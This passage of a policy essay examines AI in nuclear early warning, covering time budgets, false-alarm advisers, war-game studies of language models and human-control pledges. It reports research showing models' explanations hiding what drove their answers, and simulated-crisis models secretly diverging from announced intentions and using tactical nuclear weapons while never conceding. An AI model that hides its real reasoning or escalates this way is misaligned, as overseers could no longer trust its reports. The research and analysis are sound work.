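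The two accidents are weak evidence of how often such errors happen, since investigators seldom write long reports about crews who judged correctly. But they make it hard to recommend that crews simply trust machines more or less, because more trust in the ship's data might have saved Flight 655, while more doubt about the Patriot's classification might have saved the Tornado. A crew cannot know beforehand whether to trust or doubt the machine's answer unless it can compare that answer with a separate source of information.

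### A test for early-warning crews

To settle whether nuclear warning crews trust machine warnings by the right amount, researchers would have to test serving crews in their own simulators over weeks of ordinary shifts. The crews would work with software that handled hundreds of routine launches correctly before it made a serious error. In one scenario it would falsely report an attack, and in another it would miss a real launch that was visible in the radar data. In a third, it would correctly warn of an attack that did not look the way crews expect, because if every warning were false, crews could do well by disbelieving all of them.

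Researchers would assign crews at random to work with or without the software. Some crews with the software would use a version that had been consistently accurate, and others would use one that had made occasional visible errors. Some crews would record their own assessment before seeing the software's, and others afterwards. The researchers would also vary what they told crews about the software's testing, independently of its real record, to find out whether officers rely on what they are told or on how the software has performed.

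Researchers would need to compare each crew's answer with the probability that the available evidence justified, as well as with what happened in the scenario. Crews with automation bias would endorse the false attack or overlook the unreported launch more often than crews without the software. Crews with algorithm aversion would dismiss the correct warning more often than crews who saw the same sensor data without the machine's assessment. Shanahan's fear would be much less justified if crews with consistently accurate software caught as many false attacks as crews without software.

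The main obstacle is finding enough crews. Researchers would need about 175 independent decisions in each group to distinguish reliably between error rates as far apart as the public's 18 per cent and the cadets' 8 per cent. If a crew starts to expect tricks after two surprises, it can supply only two usable decisions, so each group would need nearly 90 crews, probably more than any country has on nuclear warning duty. The armed forces could repeat the test for several years as crews rotate, or include crews from missile defence and air defence, who face similar decisions with less at stake.

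## Whether AI can buy time and help interpret a warning

Even a crew that trusted its software the right amount would need time to compare the software's answer with other evidence. Messmer and Higgins hope AI will provide that time. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, thinks faster detection might give a president more time to make a prudent decision, and says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that even a few minutes matter a lot. Adding up the stages of the warning chain shows how many minutes AI could save at most.

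### Two time budgets

The table sets out two illustrative budgets. The first follows Blair's timeline for a Russian missile aimed at the United States. The second is for a missile fired at New Delhi on a low trajectory from a Pakistani air base about 600 kilometres away. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculated that such a flight could take as little as 300 seconds. Scientific American's *Perilous Pursuit* (2008) estimated that the radar India had bought from Israel could detect the missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch. The second budget uses the American figure of three minutes for the crew's assessment.

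| Stage | 30-minute flight | 5-minute flight | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the missile | 1 minute | 110 seconds, including its course | Slightly |
| Crew assesses the warning | 3 minutes | 180 seconds | Yes, this is the main saving |
| Reach the leader and advisers | Up to 5 minutes | 10 seconds left | Slightly, since people have to answer and talk |
| Brief the leader | 1 minute | None left | Slightly, with a clearer display |
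| Radar confirms the attack | Minutes 10 to 15, during deliberation | Radar made the first detection | No, the missile has to rise into view |
| Leader deliberates | 7 minutes | None left | This is the time AI is meant to lengthen |
| Leader gives the order and staff send it | 3 minutes | None left | Slightly |
| Launch crews authenticate the order | 2 minutes | None left | Only by weakening a safeguard |
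| Missiles leave their silos | 5 minutes | None left | No |

In the American case, software that cut the crew's assessment from three minutes to one would give the president nine minutes instead of seven. Removing the assessment would give ten. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) likewise concluded in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, that even perfect detection would provide only "additional seconds or minutes" in a large attack. They thought the extra minutes would be most useful if a missile was aimed at Washington, because the president might have time to escape. Otherwise, they suggested giving priority to reducing false alarms.

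The saved minutes would also come before radar confirmation, when the president has only infrared data. The president would still have only two to seven minutes between that confirmation and the deadline, when the evidence is strongest.

Experts' estimates of the deadline differ by more time than AI is likely to save. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best to weigh the options, while Blair estimates seven. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes another estimate by Blair that land-based missiles would fire two or three minutes after the president's order, but his 2019 timeline allows about five minutes for this step.

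In the South Asian case, the crew finishes its assessment ten seconds before the missile lands. If software made the assessment instantly, 190 seconds would remain. At the American pace, it would take 11 minutes to reach the leader, give the briefing, send the order and authenticate it, even if the leader decided at once. Mian and colleagues estimate that a missile on a normal trajectory would fly for about eight minutes, which is still too short for those steps. NTI considers it extremely unlikely that warning of a launch would reach either country's prime minister before the missile arrived.

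Mian and colleagues concluded that India or Pakistan would at best have time to confirm that warning signals were genuine, and that any response before impact would have to be predetermined and automatic. Better software would make such a response easier to build but would not give anyone time to deliberate. India's declared policy is to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, so its leaders do not have to respond before impact unless they adopt launch on warning.

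### Who keeps the saved minutes

A faster assessment gives a leader more time only if everyone else's deadlines stay the same. The president's deadline depends on when the ICBMs must leave their silos, which faster software does not change. But commanders set earlier deadlines. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines in under two minutes, before its officers had worked out that the warning was false. If software let warning crews report at minute two instead of minute four, commanders could start precautions two minutes sooner, and the president might gain no time.

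An adversary's new weapons can also cancel out the time a government gains from better software. Chambers and colleagues expected advanced cruise missiles and fast, manoeuvring gliders to reduce the time available, because existing sensors detect them late.

AI that speeds up warning may give leaders more time to decide if their country already plans to launch on warning, but it could leave other leaders with less. A country that cannot confirm an attack before the missiles land has to wait, and its leaders may then have hours or days to decide how to respond. If better software makes launch on warning practical and the country adopts it, its leaders will have only a few minutes.

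Chambers and colleagues wanted the saved time to be used to consult advisers. They also stressed that firing is never the default, and that several administrations had chosen not to rely on launching after tactical warning. If that is right, the deadline is less strict than Blair's timeline implies. Forces that can survive an attack would relieve far more pressure than faster software. But Chambers and colleagues opposed giving up the option of prompt launch, arguing that it helps deter a Russian first strike.

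Evaluators could use records from exercises to find out who gets the time a new AI system saves. They would compare the times of the first assessment, the president's briefing and the deadline for an order before and after the system was introduced. If the assessment and briefing came earlier but the deadline did not, the president would have more time to decide. No such comparison appears to be public.

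### Finding and disabling missiles before launch

If AI could locate missiles while they were still on the ground, it might seem to remove the time problem. American planners call attacks on missiles before launch "left of launch", because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memorandum by the heads of the US Army and Navy. The term covers air or missile strikes on launchers, and since 2014 planners have added cyberattacks and sabotage. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected when a 2019 Pentagon review made strikes on launchers part of missile defence, arguing that Russia and China would see this as a capability for striking first.

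Acting before launch imposes a different deadline, because a mobile launcher may drive away soon after software finds it and commanders would have to strike quickly. Vaddi imagines conventional weapons already circling nearby that could hit a launcher soon after an order. He sees this as a benefit because the United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons. He also describes a president giving blanket approval to an option and leaving autonomous weapons to carry out the individual strikes. The president would then make one decision early, without considering what each launcher was doing.

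The evidence is also thinner before a launch than after one. After a launch, sensors have detected a missile, and their data can be used to calculate where it is going. Before a launch, they may have detected only a vehicle leaving its shelter, which could be part of an exercise, a precaution or an attack. A president who receives a false report of a launch can wait for radar to check it, but bombing launchers because of a false prediction would start a war.

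The New Republic reports that software from Rhombus Power, the company credited with forecasting the invasion of Ukraine, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78 per cent, but the figure does not account for how hard the predictions were. For example, if software were right 78 per cent of the time whether or not a launch was coming, and a crisis had raised the chance of a launch to one in 1,000, then the chance of a launch after the software predicted one would still be only about one in 280.

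Supporters can point out that destroying a missile on the ground might save a city, and that the same surveillance can calm a crisis. Rhombus told Politico that it had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that movements at Pakistani bases were not the nuclear escalation they might have seemed. If the company's account is accurate, it supports using AI to rule out an attack more than it supports using AI to choose targets.

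### An adviser that looks for a false alarm

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, published by the online magazine War on the Rocks, proposed software that would look for evidence that an alarm was false. He thought AI would add only a little speed because existing computers had already dealt with much of the information overload, but that those computers had done nothing about a decision-maker's fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Engineers would train the software on past false alarms, and it would check an alert from several angles. He based the idea on Petrov and Perroots, who both distrusted the evidence in front of them in 1983.

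Past alarms show what the adviser would need to know:

- the position of the moon for the Thule alarm of 1960
- whether anyone was running a test, for 1962 and 1979
- satellite and radar data that had not passed through NORAD's computer, for June 1980
- the angles between the sun, the clouds and the satellite, for 1983
- Norway's notice of its rocket launch, for 1995

Most of this is ordinary record-keeping. A conventional program could check the moon's position or a test schedule in less than a second, and a language model might find a launch notice sent to the wrong office. The hard part is getting the records to the software by a route the original fault has not affected.

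There has been no real nuclear attack to train on, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would have a perfect record so far. Its verdict would therefore be worthless, and only the specific evidence it found would be useful.

In an example with invented numbers, glare of the kind that misled the Soviet satellites is present 2 per cent of the time but accompanies 80 per cent of false alarms. In a crisis where an alarm means a 91 per cent chance of attack, finding glare would lower that chance to about 20 per cent, and finding none would raise it to about 98 per cent. An adviser that reported only reasons for doubt would leave out the second result, which a leader needs just as much. An adversary who knew about the check could choose a time of glare to attack.

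Betts warned that colleagues soon treat an appointed dissenter's objections as a ritual, and a crew would probably do the same with software that objected to every alarm. Sankaran's proposal is most convincing as a rapid search for innocent causes, in which the AI adviser reports everything it checked and what it found. That would help a crew understand an alarm and take almost no time, but it would not help them interpret a real launch whose purpose was unclear.

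### Why an explanation may not give the real reason

A language model could explain its assessment in clear prose, but the explanation might not describe how it reached the assessment. The model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting what should come next, and developers train it to produce text that people find helpful and convincing. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the calculations behind the assessment.

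Experiments have found that a language model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their explanations were plausible but did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's explanation mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a crew would need evidence of that for the model it was using.

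In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found a similar hidden influence. They asked models whether a state should join an arms control agreement and shuffled the order of the two answers. Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever answer came second 65 per cent of the time, so an explanation that covered only the agreement would have left out one of the causes.

An explanation can still be useful if it makes claims that people can check. If the software reports that the sun was within a few degrees of the satellite's line of sight, an officer can look that up without knowing how the software reached that conclusion. But if it reports that an adversary's behaviour "appears defensive", there may be nothing to look up. The provenance that the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for would help officers check facts, but it would not show how much weight the model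 gave each fact.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

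Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to simulated accidents in his main text, although some of his footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

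GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline (17 per cent) and in all eight games with one, counting both sides when it played itself. Payne did not test the same scenario with and without a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. He also repeated few games, which makes it hard to measure how much the results varied by chance.

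The models' forecasts are more relevant to warning than their attacks. In two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted restraint because GPT-5.2 had a record of bluffing, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike. In one of those games, Gemini had noted that the bluffing might conceal a real attack. Israeli analysts made a comparable mistake in 1973, when they explained away the preparations they had seen.

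Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler design with far more repetition. Their August 2026 benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences to the scenario. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

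The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This is a demanding measure, since a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it all five times for only 44 per cent of prompts. More troublingly, for 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would not know that another run might have recommended the opposite.

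When the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear recommendations increased by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The added sentences had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing the country the models advised made more difference. The average rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes referred to those policies.

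### From games to advice

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended using them in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, because a game has many turns and an answer is a single choice. Even so, the model's behaviour depended on whether it was playing to win or answering a question, so neither figure describes how it behaves in general, and interpreting warnings would be a third situation.

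Such a tool might summarise sensor data or list possible causes of an alarm, leaving a person to accept, question or ignore its output and choose what to do. Neither study measured how people would respond to such output. Nor did either compare the models with people in the same scenarios, so the results do not show whether officers would have escalated less. The models Jensen and colleagues tested could not ask for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful warning. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers. A working system would also have its own instructions, documents and software, any of which could change its behaviour.

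The instability is more likely to matter when a model gives advice. If chance can change a recommendation from non-nuclear to nuclear, it may also change which explanation of an alarm a model ranks first.

Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, and the model answers they published could be used in one. Researchers could select prompts to which the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, then randomly assign officers to see one answer or the other. A third group would see no advice. Any difference in choices between the first two groups would show how much random variation in the model's answers influenced the officers. With about 140 officers in each group, the trial could reliably detect a rise in nuclear choices from 20 to 35 per cent.

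A second trial could test how well officers interpret warnings, using simulated alarms whose causes the researchers knew. Some officers would receive only a verdict from the software, some a fluent explanation, and some a list of facts they could check. Half of each group would get three extra minutes. The researchers would record how often the officers identified the cause, how confident they were, and what they did with the extra time. If the officers with more time were no more accurate, the minutes saved by AI would help little unless the AI also gave people facts they could check.

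## Proposals for keeping human judgement in the decision

Most governments that have responded to AI in nuclear command have promised that a person will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That promise guards against a machine launching them by itself, but it does little for a leader who gives the order because software has misled them. Other proposals aim to help that leader by changing the software, training crews differently, limiting what forces do in response to a doubtful warning, or removing the deadline for deciding.

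### What the pledges and laws cover

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet the Washington group reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements from the seven nuclear-armed states other than Israel and North Korea. All seven want people to control nuclear weapons. Some statements also cover the information leaders receive, while others cover only the decision to fire. The table compares the main American and allied texts with what US and Chinese leaders have agreed.

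| Text | What people must control | Does it cover warning? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Probably, through "informing" | The Trump administration restated it in looser words in May 2026 |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Political statement without agreed definitions |
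| US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | The execution of the president's decisions | No | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| US Directive 3000.09, revised January 2023 | The use of force by weapons with some autonomy | Not directly | President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 |
| NATO's AI strategy, revised 2024 | Military AI in general | In principle | Alliance policy, not law |
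| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions involving AI, by the American account | Unclear | Spoken only |

The 2022 review's commitment covers missile warnings because it includes the word "informing", and a missile warning informs the president's decision. Britain and France made the same commitment jointly with the United States in August 2022, and Pakistan endorsed similar wording at a 2024 summit in South Korea. But nobody has explained what "informing" requires. Missile-warning radars have filtered out clutter for decades without anyone approving each deletion, and a filter that deletes a real missile affects what the president learns. Governments presumably mean something narrower, such as having a person endorse the assessment before it goes up the chain of command, but they have not committed to that either.

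The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop doesn't help here because it describes an operator who selects and authorises targets, and a warning system has no targets to authorise. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, finds the same lack of clarity. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" or "explainability" into international agreements because neither term has a clear legal definition, an objection that is true even though it is convenient for Russia.

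The American wording loosened slightly in May 2026. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing the president. In its report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2022 wording seems to require a person at every critical step, while one officer at one point in the chain could satisfy the 2026 wording. The change may be careless drafting rather than a change of policy.

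Congress went less far in Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, a statement that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human action to execute a president's decision. AI Frontiers overstates the wording when it counts the section among the laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions". *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the section, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep authority over the use of the weapons. A warning crew could therefore rely entirely on software without anyone breaching the section.

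President Trump signed the next year's act on 18 December 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The AI provisions that LawAI, a legal research group, considers most notable include a steering committee on future AI, a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of these is specifically about nuclear warning, though the assessment framework could be useful if the Pentagon applied it to warning software.

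In late 2025, a large majority of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution's title is broad enough to include warning, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against this one. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes a vote on a different resolution. In October 2026, India told an Assembly committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India then endorsed the principle that people should decide on nuclear use, which does not cover warning.

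Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, along with testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon does not work as intended. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Software that only reports a missile is not a weapon, so the directive does not govern it directly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. That would bring some fusion systems under the directive, though probably not those that only warn.

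In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as a directive to accelerate AI adoption. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left less room for commanders' judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. NATO's strategy comes closer to addressing the problem of understanding a warning, because its principles include explainability and traceability. But as Phua points out in an RSIS commentary, a reliable system with responsible operators can still create pressure to act before anyone knows what a warning means.

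Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi only urged cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither government put the understanding into a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Bessent's version goes beyond nuclear weapons and might cover a decision to raise readiness based on a machine's warning, but either government could easily deny having agreed to it.

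Pledges still have some use because they make it embarrassing for a government to automate a launch openly. They also give diplomats a starting point, as the former officials on ChinaTalk say of the 2024 statement. But people were in the loop in every false alarm from 1960 to 1995, and so was the captain of the *Vincennes* when the ship fired on an airliner. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

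### Why a state might want an automated threat

A leader may also gain from giving up control, or appearing to. Two nuclear powers in a confrontation are like two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether an automated launch system has the same effect.

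In one experiment, members of the public and members of Parliament (MPs) in Britain imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to fire, and in the other, an AI system would fire automatically if Russia's early warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

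| Who took part | Did they think nuclear use more likely under the automated threat? | Were they less willing to defy it? | Did they think an accident more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear difference |

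Participants in the first experiment were told outright that a computer would make the final decision. The later two experiments omitted this statement because a real system might include an override, and some of the effects weakened. The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. They thought Russia about equally likely to fire in either case (39 per cent against 38), yet were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

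This is limited evidence that automation gives a country an advantage. The automated version stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have doubts. Explicit threats of both kinds also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Still, a leader who cared more about winning a confrontation than about avoiding accidents could find the result somewhat encouraging. In the scenario, the AI fires on a warning that nobody has checked, so any of the Cold War's false alarms could have set it off.

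Automation might also appeal to a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that it made leaders less dangerous in a crisis, because they could wait out a doubtful warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. His argument has some force for a system that waits for explosions, but it does not apply to one that reacts to radar warnings.

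### Designing software that a crew can question

Provenance records would let a crew see which sensors and reports lie behind an alert. In June 1980 officers rejected the false numbers quickly because they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A good display would automatically show whether each sensor had detected the reported missile, had found nothing despite being in a position to detect it, or could not yet have seen it. A sensor's failure to detect a missile is evidence against an attack only if the sensor could have seen the missile by then, which the Soviet radars in 1983 could not.

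The Defense Innovation Unit asked for provenance in a Pentagon purchasing document in September 2026, but no finished product is public. It is unclear whether anybody would have time to read the provenance. A list of 40 inputs would be useless three minutes into a warning, so the display would have to show contradictions first and leave the rest for an analyst with more time.

Having warning software state its uncertainty would address false confidence, the danger that worries Shanahan most. Uncertainty is usually given as a percentage, but nobody can calibrate one for nuclear attacks. The software could more usefully list the explanations that the evidence has not ruled out, along with the observation that would distinguish them and when it should arrive. For example, an alert might read "missile or sunlight on cloud; radar can show which from minute 11". An officer can act on that without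 trusting the software's probability estimate. However, the software might list only the explanations its designers thought of.

Engineers can also keep independent sensors separate, so that a fault in one does not spread into the combined picture. The sensors would need separate communication lines and separate programs, preferably trained on different data, because programs trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. Crews could see the separate readings alongside the combined picture. The United States already has part of this safeguard in its dual phenomenology rule, but it has not settled how to apply that rule to the larger networks of mixed sensors that Hays describes. Separation costs money, and it will sometimes give a crew conflicting readings during a real attack.

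If CNN's sources are right, a chatbot supplied the main finding in the report about the Chinese ship, and a label would have shown readers this. A useful label would mark the claims that a model produced and name the person who checked them and the original document used. A general "AI-assisted" label would soon mean nothing, because analysts will use AI for translation and spelling in nearly every report. Classified networks could attach the detailed label automatically and keep it attached when someone copied the text. An analyst could still retype a claim to avoid the label, and readers might discount good work because a machine had helped. By CNN's account, analysts have no common rules for verifying AI output, and they probably have none for labelling it either.

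Another option is to leave AI out of the steps where a mistake could be catastrophic. Lin sees benefits in using AI for planning and for predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but wants decisions about AI in nuclear systems to put reducing catastrophic risks first. A wrong maintenance forecast grounds an aircraft or delays a repair. This rule is simple and needs no new technology, but it is harder to apply when low-risk systems supply information to critical ones. If a maintenance program wrongly reported that a radar was working, a crew could take the fact that it had detected nothing as evidence that no missile was coming.

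### Training and drills with false alarms

Good displays help only crews who know how to use them, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had little practice at identifying false alarms. Training could provide that practice by having crews use software that is usually right and then letting it fail, so that they learn which kinds of evidence expose its mistakes. Lectures on AI may be a poor substitute, since the West Point results do not show that knowing about AI made the cadets more careful.

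Crews might learn most from false alarms they did not expect, but staging these on live warning screens would be a serious mistake. Airport security agencies do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, because real weapons are too rare to keep screeners alert, but they tell the screener about the fake within moments. In a crisis where the chance of attack is one in 1,000 on a given day, an alarm from the invented sensor used earlier means about a 91 per cent chance of attack. If commanders also put a realistic drill on the screen about once a month, nearly every alarm would be a drill, so the figure would drop to about 3 per cent and crews would learn to wait for someone to tell them it was a test.

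A drill on the live system could also spread to other command posts, as the simulated attack of 1979 did. Drills should therefore run on simulators with no connection to the live system, like the separate test site the Air Force built afterwards. The crew then knows that no real missile is in the air, and loses some of the fear that affects judgement. Instructors can keep part of the surprise by not telling the crew whether the scenario is an attack or a false alarm. Some scenarios also need to be attacks that look odd, or crews will learn that they always get a good mark for disbelieving the warning.

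National leaders need the same practice. A president who rehearses only the choice among strike options gets no practice in waiting for radar confirmation. At lower levels, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers after the 1980 alarms to check the sensors first. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published results of drills in which its warning crews faced errors made by machine-learning software.

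### Four questions about a response

Phua's proposal concerns what a government does while it is still uncertain. He separates five kinds of response: internal alerts, readiness measures that can be reversed, visible military movements, public signals and commitments to allies. Before acting on an AI-enabled warning, leaders would ask whether others can see the response, whether the government can reverse it if later information changes the assessment, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options before they understand the situation.

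In an invented example, two countries, Arden and Brona, are quarrelling over a blockade. At two in the morning, Arden's fusion software reports that 12 of Brona's 18 mobile missile launchers have left their garages, and estimates a 70 per cent chance that Brona is preparing to fire. The launchers have left in similar numbers 30 times over the past five years, always for exercises.

| Arden's possible response | Visible? | Reversible? | Commits Arden? | Narrows later options? |
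|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a second team to check the data and look for an announced exercise | No | Yes | No | No |
| Call bomber crews back to base | Perhaps | Yes | No | Slightly, as crews tire |
| Ask Brona privately what it is doing | Yes, to Brona | No, since Brona learns what Arden can see | No | Rarely |
| Send the bombers to other airfields | Yes | The bombers can return, but Brona may already have reacted | No | Yes, if Brona responds |
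| Publicly threaten retaliation | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Promise an ally to join its defence | Probably | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Arden can start the first step immediately and probably the second. It should leave the threat and the promise until it knows more. The decision about the bombers is harder, because they may not survive if Arden waits and Brona attacks. The four questions cover only the harm that acting could do, so Arden must separately estimate the chance of an attack and the harm that waiting could do.

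Arden can start from the 30 earlier departures. If tonight resembles those nights, a chance of attack above 10 per cent would be surprising, whatever the software reports, but the blockade is a reason to think tonight may be different. If sending the bombers away needlessly would do one-twentieth as much harm as losing them on the ground, Arden should send them once the chance of attack passes about 5 per cent. If Brona's likely reaction makes sending them away needlessly four times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Asking whether the response is visible makes Arden account for that reaction, which could change the decision here.

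Visibility is hard to judge. Even calling staff in at night may look like a sign of war to the other side, as the KGB's interest in lit windows showed. A visible step can also be the safer one, since Brona might be less alarmed by bombers that Arden had announced and explained than by a secret alert its spies discovered.

Phua published his questions in June 2026, and no government is known to have adopted them. They could be useful well before a crisis for testing standing procedures. In June 1980, Pacific Command launched an aircraft because its rules required it once a conference had met, although officers had already established that there was no attack. Anyone who had applied Phua's first question to that rule beforehand would have had good reason to change it.

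### Ending launch on warning

A government that gives up launch on warning no longer has to fire its land-based missiles before an attack arrives. On Blair's timeline, the president could wait to see whether anything exploded instead of deciding by minute 17. No software is likely to give the president as much extra time. Giving up launch on warning also guards against the worst result of a false alarm, a mistaken launch, even if every sensor and officer is wrong.

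A leader can rule out launching under attack by removing the option from war plans, or engineers can make the missiles slower to fire, for example by storing warheads separately. The second approach, called de-alerting, has a precedent from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older ICBMs off alert. President Obama told the Pentagon in 2013 to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, but kept the option. Since 1998 India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for de-alerting, and it declares that it would never use nuclear weapons first. China, by contrast, has been building the sensors for a launch-on-warning posture.

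Supporters of launch on warning object that an enemy might attack if it expected to catch the missiles in their silos. Chambers and colleagues took this view in 2019. But submarines carry roughly half of the United States' deployed warheads, and an attacker cannot count on finding them, so an enemy that destroyed every silo would still face enormous retaliation. The objection is stronger for a country with few submarines or none, especially if AI makes its mobile launchers easier to find. Such a country would need better protection for its missiles before it could safely wait.

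A second problem with de-alerting is that both sides may hurry to put the warheads back if a crisis begins, and each would see the other preparing. Phua's sequence of precaution and reaction would then centre on nuclear missiles. Removing the option from war plans avoids this race because there is nothing physical to reverse, but no outsider could confirm that a government had done it. Neither approach would stop a leader from sending bombers into the air on a false warning or misreading an exercise as preparation for war.

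### Launch notices, shared data and hotlines

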